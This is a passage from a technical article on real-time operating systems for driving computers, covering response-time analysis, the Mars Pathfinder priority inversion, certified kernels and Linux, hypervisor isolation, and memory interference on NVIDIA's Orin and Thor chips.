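| Planning | 30 ms | 100 ms | 30, 48, 58, 60, 60 | 60 ms |

For planning, the calculation starts with the task's own 30 ms. In that time, control comes due three times and localisation twice, adding 6 ms and 12 ms for a total of 48 ms. In 48 ms, control comes due five times and localisation three times, which raises the total to 58 ms. In 58 ms, control comes due a sixth time, which raises the total to 60 ms. Repeating the calculation with 60 ms gives the same total.

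All three tasks meet their deadlines. The utilisation test alone could not have confirmed this, because their combined utilisation of 0.8 is just above the general limit of 0.78 for three tasks.

A small increase in a task's execution time can lengthen its response time by much more. Planning finishes at 60 ms, exactly when control and localisation come due again. If planning needed 30.1 ms of execution time instead of 30, both would run once more before it finished, and its longest response time would rise to 68.1 ms. A safety margin on execution time therefore does not ensure the same margin on response time.

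### What the calculation assumes

The equation holds for one core, or for several if each task stays on its own core and engineers analyse every core separately. It also requires that:

- nobody has underestimated a worst-case execution time, including the kernel's own work;
- no task comes due more often than its stated period;
- each deadline falls no later than the task's next release;
- no task pauses halfway to wait for something else, such as a result from the graphics processor.

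Liu and Layland assumed that tasks have regular periods and constant run times, and called these their most important and least defensible assumptions. Driving software fits neither assumption well. Yano and Azumi add that the scheduler handles small pieces of software one at a time, while the deadline that matters for safety applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. Programs on other cores can also lengthen the run time C by competing for memory.

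Audsley and colleagues show how to relax the assumption that a task becomes ready at perfectly regular intervals. A task j may have to wait up to Jj for a message before it can start. If one release is late and the next is on time, the gap between them is shorter than the period, so the equation needs ⌈(R + Jj)/Tj⌉ in place of ⌈R/Tj⌉. In their example, an urgent task runs for 3 time units every 12, and a less urgent one runs for 6 and must finish within 10. Without any wait, the less urgent task finishes by 9. If a message can delay the urgent task by up to 4 units, the less urgent one can take 12 and miss its deadline.

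They also applied the method to 18 tasks in an aircraft's weapons system. An older test could guarantee the deadlines of only eight. The new calculation showed that one task could miss its deadline, as it had in earlier simulations. But a second task also missed its 200 ms deadline once in the simulations, although the calculation put its longest response at about 145 ms. Audsley and colleagues suspected that the figures for the operating system's own work were too low. An increase of only 3.2% would have pushed the response past 150 ms, when four other tasks were due to run again. That extra delay would have given three more tasks time to run first, and the second task would have missed its deadline.

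### Priority inversion on Mars

The term B in the equation is small only if a lower-priority task releases its lock quickly. In July 1997, the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander began resetting a few days after landing because a lower-priority task held its lock too long. The computer ran VxWorks, an off-the-shelf RTOS. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, described the failure in detail in a reply to Jones's *What really happened on Mars?* (1997).

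The lander's software exchanged data with its instruments in cycles of 125 ms. One high-priority task distributed the results of each cycle, and a second, with an even higher priority, prepared the next. The failure took four steps:

1. A low-priority weather task took a lock inside a standard VxWorks function.
2. Medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The distribution task needed the same lock, so it had to wait for the weather task, which in turn had to wait for the medium-priority tasks.
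4. The preparation task started, found that the distribution task had not finished, and reset the computer.

This is priority inversion, in which an urgent task waits while less urgent tasks that do not use the lock keep running. Suppose control and planning in the three-task example share a lock, and planning may hold it for 0.5 ms. Control should then respond within 2.5 ms. But if localisation interrupts planning while it holds the lock, control needs 8.5 ms, and another 2 ms medium-priority task would make it miss its deadline.

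The remedy is priority inheritance. When an urgent task has to wait for a lock, the task holding the lock temporarily takes on the urgent task's priority. On Pathfinder, this would have let the weather task run ahead of the medium-priority tasks and release the lock.

VxWorks already offered this option. Its supplier, Wind River, had left the option off in that function for speed, and the setting that controlled it was undocumented. The team switched it on by sending a software patch to Mars, and the resets stopped. Jones had reported that engineers chose to leave inheritance off, but Reeves wrote that nobody had made that decision and that they "just missed it."

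The team reproduced the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours, using a tracing tool that it had deliberately left in the flight software. It had seen the problem before landing but could not repeat it. Reeves explains in *Priority Inversion* that the resets happened only under heavy load, and that data rates on Mars were higher than in the tests. Each reset ended the lander's activities for the day, and a car on a motorway does not have that much time to recover.

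Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990) had already analysed inheritance and a stricter method, the priority ceiling protocol, in *Priority inheritance protocols*. Under plain inheritance, an urgent task that needs several locks may have to wait for several lower-priority tasks in turn. The ceiling protocol limits the wait to one critical section, the code a task runs while holding a lock. It does this by refusing a request for a free lock if granting it could later make an urgent task wait twice.

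Some engineers object that priority inheritance doesn't remove the cause of the delay, and that designers should keep urgent tasks from sharing locks with slow ones. That is sound advice for new code, but it would not have helped the Pathfinder team much, because the lock was inside a function they had bought and they did not know their tasks shared it.

### Memory, time and a fixed list of tasks

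Response-time analysis assumes that each program behaves as specified, so an RTOS also needs ways to contain programs that don't. The oldest is memory protection, in which hardware checks each memory access a program makes. If the program tries to write outside its own area, the operating system can stop it before it damages another program's data. Large processors use a memory management unit, while small microcontrollers have a simpler memory protection unit that guards a few regions.

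Priorities keep less urgent tasks from delaying an urgent one, but if a high-priority program enters an endless loop, every lower-priority program on that core stops. Time partitions prevent this by giving each program a fixed window in a repeating cycle, but they also lengthen response times. If a program gets 4 ms of every 10 ms, an event that arrives just after its window closes has to wait 6 ms, even when the processor is idle.

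Other systems give each program a budget, such as 4 ms of processor time in every 10 ms, without fixing when the program runs. Davis and Burns, in *Hierarchical Fixed Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, extend response-time analysis to applications that share a processor under such budgets.

Interrupts need a limit too, since a faulty sensor could send thousands a second. West's *A Software and Hardware Architecture for Next-Generation Automotive Systems* describes Quest, an RTOS that budgets processor time for interrupt handling as well as for ordinary tasks. Quest's test for missed deadlines extends Liu and Layland's limit and counts a share u of the processor budgeted for interrupts as (2 − u)u, so a 5% budget counts as almost 10%.

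Quest runs on an industrial PC alongside a copy of Linux, which runs the driver-assistance program openpilot. West's slides also compare how well the two systems schedule data transfers from USB devices. Across all combinations of up to five periodic requests, Quest failed to find a schedule in about 150,000 cases and Linux in about 95 million. West is chief software architect at Drako Motors, which builds its vehicle software on Quest, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

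The strictest systems use static configuration, in which developers fix every task, priority, lock and memory area before they build the program. Nothing can create a new task while the car is driving, so the sum in the response-time equation covers every task that will ever run. However, adding a function means rebuilding the software and repeating the analysis.

### The systems on sale

Kernels differ mainly in how much they contain. A microkernel contains only essentials such as scheduling and message passing between programs. Drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, so a faulty driver can crash without crashing the kernel. A separation kernel mainly divides the computer into partitions that cannot interfere with one another.

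| System | Design | Usual place in a driving computer |
|---|---|---|
| QNX | microkernel | main processor cores |
| VxWorks | larger kernel, with protected processes as an option | main processor cores |
| INTEGRITY | separation kernel | main processor cores |
| PikeOS | separation kernel that can also host other operating systems | main processor cores |
| SAFERTOS | small kernel | microcontroller or safety island |
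| AUTOSAR Classic | specification for statically configured systems | safety microcontroller |
| AUTOSAR Adaptive | specification for services on top of another operating system | main processor cores |
| Zephyr | small open-source kernel | microcontroller |

AUTOSAR is an industry partnership that writes specifications, and several suppliers sell products based on them. A single car may contain several of these systems. For example, QNX might run the planner on the main chip while an AUTOSAR Classic system on the microcontroller checks the planner's commands. A 2022 table by West listed QNX and Linux together in NVIDIA's driving platform. For BMW, it listed INTEGRITY for vehicle control and Linux for the displays.

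QNX OS for Safety 8.0, released in August 2025 as a safety element out of context, meets ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, according to Autosphere's *QNX Launches QNX OS for Safety (QOS) 8.0* (2025). The matching file system reached only ASIL B, according to AEE Mobility's *QNX*. An ASIL D function that reads its settings from a file therefore needs another check on the data, such as a checksum.

VxWorks, INTEGRITY, PikeOS and SAFERTOS have all been offered in versions certified to ISO 26262 up to ASIL D. Each certificate applies to a particular version, and often to particular processors, so a buyer has to check that it covers the combination in the car. AUTOSAR's specifications have no ASIL rating, so certificates apply to suppliers' implementations of them. With AUTOSAR Adaptive, the underlying operating system also needs its own certificate.

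Zephyr had no safety certificate as of 2026. Its developers aim to certify it first to IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial electronics, and may pursue ISO 26262 afterwards. TFiR reports that the certifying authority has approved the concept, so certification should follow if the project carries out its plan. The plan covers about 15,000 of more than 2.4 million lines of code, according to inovex's *Zephyr's Roadmap to a Pre-Certified Kernel for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026). Those lines, less than 1% of the total, include the scheduler and the other core services. A carmaker that needs a device driver outside the plan would have to supply the safety evidence for it.

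### What the certificate leaves to the carmaker

A certificate shows that an assessor examined how the supplier developed a particular version of the kernel and accepted that it behaves as its safety manual describes under the stated conditions. This saves a carmaker years of work on the kernel. As QNX says, customers then need to certify only the safety-critical components they build, but those components include most of what determines whether the system meets its deadlines.

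The supplier can provide figures for the kernel's delays on a particular processor. The carmaker has to find every C, T and B, choose the priorities and budgets, and check that none of its device drivers disables interrupts for too long. QNX offers a certified scheduling tool, MotionWise Schedule, that can do part of this work, but its schedule will be wrong if someone enters 30 ms for a planner that sometimes needs 45 ms. QNX's product brief says that the maker of a device must take "full ownership" of how it behaves, even when parts of it come from others.

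Under this division, the carmaker would be responsible for preventing a fault like the one that caused the Pathfinder resets. VxWorks behaved as configured, so certifying the kernel would not have prevented them. To find the fault in advance, someone would have had to list the locks inside the purchased functions and work out which tasks could hold each one. A carmaker can do this only if the supplier documents the locks or provides the source code.

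## Linux, hypervisors and the separation of critical from ordinary software

A certified RTOS limits its own delays but comes with little of the other software a driving program needs. Apollo needs camera and lidar drivers, and NVIDIA's libraries to run neural networks on a graphics processor. Belluardo, Stevanato and colleagues note in *A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving* that Linux has this software and a typical RTOS does not. NVIDIA supplies its libraries for QNX on its automotive chips, but small systems have nothing comparable. Developers also know Linux and can test a program on a desktop before putting it in a car.

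The availability of existing drivers can matter more than better timing. Giacomossi and colleagues considered Xenomai, which runs a small real-time kernel beside Linux and typically reacts faster than a real-time version of Linux itself. They rejected it because it needs specially written drivers.

Designers who want to keep Linux can either make it more predictable and argue that the result is safe enough, or run the critical programs where Linux cannot interfere with them. Many do both.

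### What PREEMPT_RT changes

PREEMPT_RT is a build option that turns Linux into a real-time kernel. Its developers maintained it as a separate set of patches for about twenty years, until Linux 6.12 included it in November 2024.

The first concerns interrupts. As in QNX, a device's signal now only wakes a thread, which by default does the work at priority 50 on a scale from 1 to 99. A braking task at priority 80 can therefore interrupt the network card's handler. However, if the braking task is waiting for data from that card, an unrelated task at priority 60 can now delay it by running before the card's handler.

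A spinlock prevents the scheduler from interrupting the task that holds it, so PREEMPT_RT also replaces most spinlocks with sleeping locks. The scheduler can interrupt a task that holds a sleeping lock, and other tasks that need the lock sleep while they wait.

Because lock holders can be interrupted, the new locks use priority inheritance to avoid the failure that reset Mars Pathfinder. They do so even when the holder is an ordinary program without a real-time priority.

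A few stretches of code still cannot be interrupted, including the scheduler and the lowest level of interrupt handling. PREEMPT_RT also does little for programs that run without a real-time priority. In the Raspberry Pi tests by Giacomossi and colleagues, a control task under the default scheduling policy started up to 9.0 ms late on the real-time kernel under load, compared with 8.6 ms on the standard one. On an idle computer, the real-time kernel did not shorten the longest delay even at the highest priority. That delay was 0.10 ms, compared with 0.06 ms on the standard kernel. The cut in the longest delay from 1.8 ms to 0.22 ms appeared only under heavy load.

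Giacomossi and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining 0.22 ms comes from cores competing for memory, which no scheduler can prevent. According to *Interference-free Operating System* (2024), however, the openEuler version of Linux cut the longest measured delay to a quarter of real-time Linux's by reducing the ways one core's kernel work disturbs another.

In *Towards Deterministic Sub-0.5 µs Response on Linux through Interrupt Isolation*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept response times on a reserved core below half a microsecond. They stop the regular timer tick on that core and hold back signals from other cores until the program running there requests them. One of those signals tells a core to discard old memory addresses. The sender gets immediate confirmation, although the reserved core may not discard the addresses until much later. In principle, the reserved core could meanwhile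 write to memory that the kernel has already given to another program.

### Why the longest measured delay is not a limit

Most published figures for real-time Linux come from cyclictest, a program that sets a timer, goes to sleep and records how late it wakes. The longest delay it finds depends on how long it runs. Bielmeier, Ramsauer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tracepoints to Timeliness*, ran it for five minutes on a small RISC-V computer with PREEMPT_RT. The longest delay was 45.56 µs in the first two seconds and 51.58 µs over the full run. The data do not rule out a delay of 60 µs in a longer run or on a hotter chip.

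The longest delay measured in a single run is also erratic. On the standard kernel under load, Giacomossi and colleagues measured a longest delay of 0.7 ms at priority 50 and 1.8 ms at priority 99. A higher priority should not make a task later, so a rare event probably occurred during the second run but not the first.

Bielmeier and colleagues try to predict the unseen delays. They record the time between successive kernel events, such as the timer interrupt and the switch to the waiting task, and build a statistical model that recombines these times at random. From two seconds of data, the model predicted a longest delay of 51.16 µs, close to the longest later measured in the full run. They recommend such methods for development and for soft deadlines, but not as a substitute for guaranteed limits in safety-critical systems.

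de Oliveira, Casini and colleagues (2020), in *Demystifying the Real-Time Linux Scheduling Latency*, took a more rigorous route. They wrote down formal rules for the order in which kernel events can occur and derived a limit from them. de Oliveira (2021), in *Demystifying real-time Linux scheduling latency*, gives the result for the task with the highest priority:

L = max(D_ST, D_POID) + D_PAIE + D_PSD + I_NMI(L) + I_IRQ(L)

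L is the longest delay before the task starts. When the task becomes ready, its core may be finishing an earlier switch between tasks (D_ST) or running code that has disabled interruptions (D_POID). Only one of these can be happening, so the formula uses the longer of the two. D_PAIE is the brief gap before the scheduler starts, and D_PSD is the scheduler's run time. The last two terms are the time taken by interrupts that arrive during L, including those that software cannot switch off. L appears on both sides of the formula, as R does in response-time analysis.

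Suppose the four D terms are 10, 40, 5 and 15 µs, which gives 60 µs without interrupts. Two devices can each interrupt once every 100 µs, for 10 µs at a time. Both may interrupt during the wait, so L is 80 µs. Cyclictest would observe 80 µs only if all these worst cases coincided in a single wake-up, whereas the formula gives 80 µs if each occurs at least once, at any time during the measurement.

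In de Oliveira's tests, the calculated limits were consistently above the longest delays that cyclictest found. They stayed in the microsecond range under realistic assumptions about interrupts and reached a few milliseconds under very pessimistic ones. De Oliveira, who worked on real-time Linux at Red Hat, considered this good enough for many safety-critical uses. A delay of 5 ms would matter little to a planner that runs every 100 ms, but it would take up half the period of a controller that runs every 10 ms.

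The derivation covers every possible order of events, but the D terms are still measured. If a rarely used driver can disable interrupts for 2 ms but never did so during the test, the calculated limit is wrong. An engineer could rule this out only by examining Linux's very large codebase.

### What the certificate for Red Hat's Linux covers

In May 2025, Red Hat announced that its In-Vehicle Operating System had been certified to ASIL B as a safety element out of context by exida, a company that assesses functional safety. CentOS's *Continuous certification for safety-critical applications* acknowledges that the system's open-source code came from a process that does not comply with any safety standard. Red Hat therefore added its own analysis and tests afterwards, following an approach that draws on ISO/PAS 8926.

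The certificate covers only part of the system. Red Hat lists memory management, scheduling, file systems, networking, timers and the drivers included with the kernel, along with a few system services and a restricted set of functions from the standard C library. The conditions of use are strict:

- Safety-critical programs may call only the certified functions, and developers must build them with Red Hat's qualified compiler.
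- Carmakers must install Red Hat's signed binary packages and may not compile the system themselves.
- The hardware must be on the approved list. In 2025 the only chip that Red Hat marked as within the safety scope was the Renesas R-Car S4.

The R-Car S4 mainly serves as a gateway between a car's networks and has no graphics processor, so this certificate is weak evidence about a computer like Orin. The condition on drivers is another obstacle, because according to Red Hat, suppliers of drivers from outside the standard kernel must certify them to ASIL B or higher. NVIDIA distributes its graphics driver outside the standard kernel, and graphics libraries are one of the main reasons for using Linux.

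The most ambitious claim is that a single kernel can run software of mixed criticality. exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (January 2025) reported that ASIL B programs could run beside QM software on one chip and one operating system. The QM programs run in a container, which is a group of programs that can see only the files and devices assigned to it. If the brake interface is not assigned to the container, it does not appear among the container's files, so the programs inside cannot open it.

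Programs in the container still use the same kernel as the ASIL B programs, so Red Hat had to show that requests from the container cannot disrupt the kernel. Its engineers sent malformed requests to every kernel function the container can reach, using a kernel that detects memory errors. They also measured the delays of critical programs while a test suite flooded the kernel with requests from the container, and injected faults to test the built-in protections. An external ASIL B watchdog is the last safeguard.

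This is serious evidence, but it consists largely of samples. Like cyclictest, the delay tests may have missed the worst combination of requests. The chip's maker still has to certify the chip, and the carmaker has to certify the complete system.

### Wind River's objections and the ELISA project

Wind River sells VxWorks, the RTOS used on the Pathfinder mission, and its own versions of Linux. Wind River's *Balancing Operating Systems for Safety-Critical Applications* argues that Linux belongs in a car but not in its safety functions. The company has built certified Linux systems several times under contract, so it accepts that they are possible, but it found them too expensive and complex.

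It bases its case partly on the size of the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines of code, compared with perhaps one million for an RTOS. This exaggerates the difference, because more than half of the kernel's lines are drivers, mostly for hardware that no car contains, and Red Hat leaves unneeded code out of its product.

Updates are a harder problem, because developers change Linux constantly and ISO 26262 requires somebody to assess the effect of every change on safety. A carmaker can avoid this work by freezing the kernel, but then it misses security fixes. If it keeps its own reduced version instead, it has to adapt each fix itself and ends up with the proprietary system it wanted to avoid. Red Hat expects automation to cut recertification to a fraction of the usual time, but it is still unknown whether the company can keep that up for the fifteen years that a car may stay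 on the road.

Wind River also objects to ISO/PAS 8926, which it says could weaken confidence in certificates by giving credit for a program's history. The company has an obvious interest in keeping Linux out of safety-related systems, and Red Hat has the opposite interest. On the evidence so far, ASIL B seems defensible for a carefully restricted Linux. Orin and Thor also reach ASIL B for random hardware faults, so a restricted Linux on either chip could run perception and planning while an ASIL D microcontroller checks the commands.

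Members of the Linux Foundation's ELISA project (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) develop shared methods, tools and worked examples that companies can use in their own safety arguments. The project does not sell a product or certify Linux. In one example, Linux draws the warning lights on a dashboard. A small program checks that the right symbol has been drawn, and a watchdog outside Linux puts the display into a safe state if the check fails or stops reporting.

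With such a monitor, developers have to show only that it will detect when Linux goes wrong, not that all of Linux is correct. The design suits a dashboard because the correct picture is known in advance and a dark screen is acceptable. A trajectory, however, has no single correct answer to compare it with, and the driving software cannot simply shut down while the car is moving. Wind River says it built a similar monitor about ten years before writing its paper, but the monitor had to be sophisticated, slowed the system down and needed extra drivers in the hypervisor.

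### Walls made by a hypervisor

A hypervisor lets several operating systems, called guests, run on one computer. It can give an RTOS and Linux separate shares of three resources.

Memory is the most thoroughly protected resource. An operating system normally translates each program's addresses into physical ones. With a hypervisor, the processor translates the result again, using a table that the guest cannot change. If a faulty Linux driver tries to write to an address that belongs to the RTOS, the table has no entry for it, so the write fails and control passes to the hypervisor.

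Devices need a similar barrier because a network card can write to memory without involving a processor core. A unit called an IOMMU checks these transfers against a table for each device. The hypervisor can then assign the card to Linux and the brake interface to the RTOS, and neither guest can use the other's device.

A hypervisor can share cores among guests or assign them permanently. Sharing uses the cores more fully, but a guest may have to wait its turn, as with the time partitions of an RTOS. A guest with its own cores never waits for another guest to give one up, but their idle time is wasted. If an RTOS has two of eight cores and uses a fifth of their time, a busy perception program cannot use the remaining time. Even guests with separate cores share caches and the path to memory, so one can slow another down.

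A type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, while a type 2 hypervisor runs as part of an ordinary operating system. If that operating system crashes, every guest stops too.

### Moving Apollo's controller to Erika

In 2021, Belluardo and colleagues tested how hard it is to split an existing driving program by dividing Apollo 5.0 on paper into a critical part for Erika, an automotive RTOS, and an ordinary part for Linux. A component qualified for Erika if it was highly safety-critical, suitable for certification and free of complex libraries and drivers. Control, the link to the vehicle's data network and the fault handler met these criteria, while perception, localisation, prediction and planning stayed on Linux.

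They then ported only the control component, which computes steering and braking commands every 10 ms. It looked simple but depended on Linux in many places:

- A library for encoding messages relied on Linux threads, which Erika lacks, so the team rewrote parts of it.
- The controller read its settings from files, and Erika had no file system in its standard form. The team packed the files into a 1 MB block inside the program.
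- The compiled component took up about 6 MB and overwrote memory that Erika needed to start. The system would not boot until the team changed its memory layout.

The two sides exchanged data through 1 MB of shared memory, with one slot each for the latest trajectory, position, vehicle status and command. On the Linux side, a small bridge replaced the old controller. The team made the bridge copy each message as soon as it came in, because if it had copied messages every 10 ms, one could have arrived just after Erika's controller checked for it and waited almost another 10 ms.

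For the test, one PC ran Apollo and another ran a driving simulator. The team drove each version for 15 minutes and measured the time from the arrival of a message to the resulting command. The distributions were very similar, so the split added little delay. But the histograms extend to between 160 and 400 ms, so a difference of a few milliseconds would be hard to see.

The experiment also did not show that the controller had become safer or more likely to meet its deadlines. The team used KVM, a type 2 hypervisor, because it was convenient for a prototype. KVM ran with Linux as the host, so a Linux crash would have stopped Erika too. The controller still depended on trajectories from Linux. Belluardo and colleagues proposed a fallback controller on Erika that would drive with simple sensors such as radar if Linux failed, but they left it for later work.

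### An RTOS and Linux side by side on a PC

The industrial PC that runs Quest beside Linux relies on a separation kernel called Quest-V, described in West's *Challenges and Experiences Building a Software-Defined Vehicle Management System*. West's group at Boston University developed the combination with Drako Motors under the name DriveOS (unrelated to NVIDIA's product of the same name). When the computer starts, Quest-V divides the cores, memory and devices between the two systems. Each system then manages its own share, and Quest-V adds no scheduling delay because it is not involved in normal operation.

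In one demonstration, Quest read the vehicle's data network through a USB adapter and passed the data through shared memory to openpilot on Linux. Openpilot's commands returned the same way. The group aimed to complete the whole loop in 10 ms while other programs kept Linux busy, and compared the design with real-time Linux running alone. Running Quest separately protects the exchange with the vehicle from load on Linux, but it cannot ensure that openpilot finishes on time, because the loop still passes through Linux, as it does in the Linux-only design.

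PCs also start slowly, which is a problem in a car whose brakes and steering depend on one. DriveOS keeps a suspended copy of its software in memory so that critical tasks can resume quickly, and its design includes a second PC as a backup.

The arrangements described so far differ mainly in what the critical program still shares with the ordinary ones:

| Arrangement | Example | What they still share |
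|---|---|---|
| Container on one kernel | Red Hat | the Linux kernel and the chip |
| Guest on a type 2 hypervisor | Apollo's controller on Erika | the host's Linux kernel and the chip |
| Guests on a separation kernel | Drako's DriveOS | a small hypervisor and the chip |
| Separate microcontroller | the partner chip of Orin or Thor | the board, and sometimes its power supply |

Moving down the table, there is less shared software to certify, but it takes more work to divide the program and connect its parts.

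### Halos OS and DAVOS

NVIDIA sells a finished version of the partitioned design, Halos OS, which it describes as having three layers in the car. The bottom layer, Halos Core, is the next generation of its DriveOS and contains the operating system and a hypervisor that isolates safety-critical functions. The middle layer is a development kit that provides a scheduler with predictable timing and a common sensor interface, so a carmaker can change a camera without rewriting the driving program. The top layer contains rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking, that are meant to keep a neural network's decisions within set limits.

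NVIDIA describes Halos Core as certified and compliant with ASIL D, and says its hypervisor keeps failures from reaching the vehicle's controls. NVIDIA's announcement gives no delay measurements or conditions of use to support these claims. An ASIL D rating for the software does not change the ASIL B that Thor reaches for random hardware faults. A carmaker would need the safety manual to judge how much the claims cover.

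Wang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *DAVOS* that the separation is itself a problem. In today's cars, they write, an RTOS runs the driving functions and another system runs the entertainment, and each manages computing power and data without regard to the other. DAVOS is a common layer that runs on top of an existing RTOS or Linux and serves both driving programs and data services such as fleet analysis.

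Its scheduler estimates confidence in the latest results from the age of the data and how well the sensors' timestamps match, rather than trying to meet every deadline. Combining a fresh lidar scan with an old camera image, for example, lowers confidence. If confidence stays low, the scheduler gives the late part of the program more urgent deadlines, switches to a simpler model or skips some runs. If that fails, it reassigns processor cores. The thresholds depend on the situation, since changing lanes and parking require different information.

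This suits perception, which can tolerate an occasional late result. But the scheduler reacts to averages over time, so it may respond too late to a single sudden delay. Although DAVOS is meant to unify the car's software, it leaves such emergencies to a separate path with hard deadlines that handles collision avoidance. DAVOS also runs on top of the basic operating system, so it cannot guarantee a time limit that the operating system does not.

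### The same walls against an intruder

A faulty entertainment system and one that an attacker has taken over can both write to the wrong memory, occupy the processor or send false messages. Isolation limits the harm in either case. West cites the attack on a Jeep Cherokee in which the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek entered through the internet-connected entertainment unit and then sent commands over the network that controls the car. Isolating the unit from that network would have made the second step much harder.

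An attacker looks for a weak point that random testing is likely to miss, so a large shared kernel is a greater concern for security than for accidental faults. West's other example is a 2019 flaw that let a program escape from a Docker container and control the host. Apollo runs in Docker containers. An intruder who takes over a Linux guest on a hypervisor still has to break through the hypervisor, which is far smaller than the Linux kernel.

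West's group is also working to isolate parts of the Linux kernel from one another. Quest-V can give these parts their own memory tables, so that a compromised driver cannot read data belonging to another part. Switching between parts takes 133 to 287 clock cycles with a special processor instruction, and over 1,000 if the hypervisor has to intervene. At 2.4 GHz, 1,000 cycles last less than half a microsecond, but a driver that switches thousands of times a second would slow down noticeably.

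Memory isolation between Linux and an RTOS cannot block the messages that the design requires them to exchange. If Linux plans the trajectory and the RTOS carries it out, an intruder in Linux can send a well-formed trajectory that leads off the road. The RTOS therefore has to check whether each trajectory is safe to follow.

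## Shared memory and graphics processors as sources of unpredictable delay

Response-time analysis assumes that each task's worst-case execution time (WCET) is known. On an off-the-shelf SoC, that time depends on how heavily other cores and the graphics processor use the shared caches and memory. A braking task can therefore finish late even if it starts on time and has a core to itself.

### How one program slows another

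A core works mostly from its caches, small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data in lines of 64 bytes. On Orin, each cluster of four cores shares a 2 MB level-3 cache, and all twelve cores share a 4 MB level-4 cache. Loading a new line usually evicts an old one. If a program on one core streams through large images, it can evict data that a control task on another core was about to reuse. The control task then has to fetch the data from main memory again.

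Main memory consists of banks, and each bank can keep only one row of data open at a time. When two cores use different rows of the same bank, the memory has to keep closing one row and opening the other. The cores also share the memory's bandwidth with the graphics processor, which can use nearly all of it.

*PairSight* (2026) gives a simple formula for the run time of work on a graphics processor, and it describes a task on an ordinary core just as well:

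T ≈ T_compute + N(L + Q)

N is the number of accesses to the shared memory, L is the time each takes on an otherwise idle chip, and Q is the extra wait per access caused by other programs. *Ripple* (2026) reports measurements of L and Q on NVIDIA's GB10, a desktop chip with the same nominal memory bandwidth as Thor. A test program on the processor cores made a chain of accesses, each of which had to finish before the next could begin. An access took an average of 126 ns on the otherwise idle chip and 284 ns while the graphics processor was streaming data, so Q was about 158 ns.

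A control task that normally takes 2 ms would therefore take 20% longer if it made about 2,500 such accesses in a row, which amounts to only 160 KB of data. Many programs would slow down less, because cores can often overlap accesses that do not depend on each other.

### Slowdowns measured on Orin and Thor

In the doctoral thesis *Demystifying Memory Interference*, Serafini measured how much the graphics processor slows programs on the processor cores of Orin and Thor. The test program on the cores read main memory at every step, which made it unusually sensitive to memory delays. Meanwhile, the graphics processor read or wrote memory as fast as it could, at either neighbouring or scattered addresses. It can merge requests for neighbouring addresses but must make a separate request for each scattered one.

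Serafini then repeated the tests with the graphics processor's work limited to two of its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), out of 16 on Orin and 20 on Thor. The last row of the table shows the worst result from a set of ordinary computing programs.

| Work on the graphics processor | Orin, all SMs | Orin, two SMs | Thor, all SMs | Thor, two SMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to neighbouring addresses | 1.55× | 1.2× | 2.5× | 1.6× |
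| Reads from scattered addresses | under 1.05× | under 1.05× | 3× | 1.4× |
| Writes to scattered addresses | 1.45× | 1.2× | 5× | about 5× |
| Ordinary computing programs | 1.4× | under 1.1× | 2.2× | 1.5× |

Thor is the newer and faster chip, but its cores slowed down much more. The scattered traffic that slowed them most used at most 65 GB/s of the 273 GB/s available, so a designer who checked only for spare bandwidth would miss the problem. Even a single SM making scattered writes saturated the memory with requests. Serafini has not yet found out why Thor is affected so badly.

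Driving software would slow down less than these figures because it also spends time calculating. If a task normally spends a share m of its time waiting for memory, and memory becomes s times slower, the task takes 1 + m(s − 1) times as long. In the worst test, a task that normally waits for memory 30% of the time would take about 17% longer on Orin and more than twice as long on Thor.

### What 20% does to the planner

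In the earlier example, one core ran control for 2 ms in every 10, localisation for 6 ms in every 20 and planning for 30 ms in every 100. Planning took at most 60 ms to respond. Suppose that interference makes every task take 20% longer:

| Task | C | T | Successive values of R | Longest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.4 ms | 10 ms | 2.4 | 2.4 ms |
| Localisation | 7.2 ms | 20 ms | 7.2, 9.6, 9.6 | 9.6 ms |
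| Planning | 36 ms | 100 ms | 36, 60, 72, 84, 93.6, 96, 96 | 96 ms |

Planning's longest response time rises by 60%, from 60 to 96 ms, because control now interrupts it up to ten times instead of six, and localisation up to five times instead of three.

At 25%, planning finishes exactly at its 100 ms deadline, and above that the core is overloaded. On Orin, the worst measured slowdown would cause a missed deadline if the tasks spent more than about 45% of their time waiting for memory. On Thor, 17% would be enough with neighbouring writes and about 6% with scattered ones.

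### Dividing the cache

Cache colouring stops programs from evicting each other's data from the cache. The address of a piece of data determines which part of the cache can hold it, and the operating system chooses part of that address when it gives a program a page of memory. The operating system can therefore sort pages into "colours" that occupy different parts of the cache, and reserve some colours for the control task.

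With this method, a program that gets a quarter of the colours also gets only a quarter of main memory. The program cannot use large 2 MB pages, which speed up address translation, because each one contains every colour. Some chips also scramble addresses with an undocumented formula, which can stop the colouring from working.

Way partitioning does a similar job in hardware. Each cache line can go in any of several places, called ways, and the chip reserves some ways for each group of cores. Arm's design for chips like Orin has 16 ways, which software can divide into at most four partitions. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) compared colouring and way partitioning on two Rockchip processors by running image-processing programs beside a program designed to interfere with their use of the cache. Both methods usually reduced the slowdown, and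 neither was consistently better. Way partitioning is easier to set up, so it seems the better default.

Partitioning helped less on Orin, where Pradhan and colleagues tested only way partitioning. The image program ran more slowly with a quarter or half of the level-3 cache to itself than with no partitions. It had lost cache space, while the level-4 cache was still shared.

Cache partitioning also fails against some kinds of memory traffic. On one Rockchip processor, long runs of writes bypass the cache and go straight to memory. They slowed an image program by a factor of 6.2 without partitions and 6.1 with three quarters of the cache reserved for it. Switching off the bypass reduced these factors to 2.2 and 1.72. A carmaker would have to find such a setting for each chip, and the supplier may not document it.

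### Budgets for memory traffic

Bandwidth regulation limits how fast each core can access memory. MemGuard, the best-known method, gives each core a budget of memory accesses for each short period. A hardware counter tracks the core's accesses and triggers an interrupt when the budget runs out. The operating system then keeps that core idle until the next period. With a budget of 1 GB/s and a period of 1 ms, a core could fetch about 15,600 64-byte cache lines before it had to stop.

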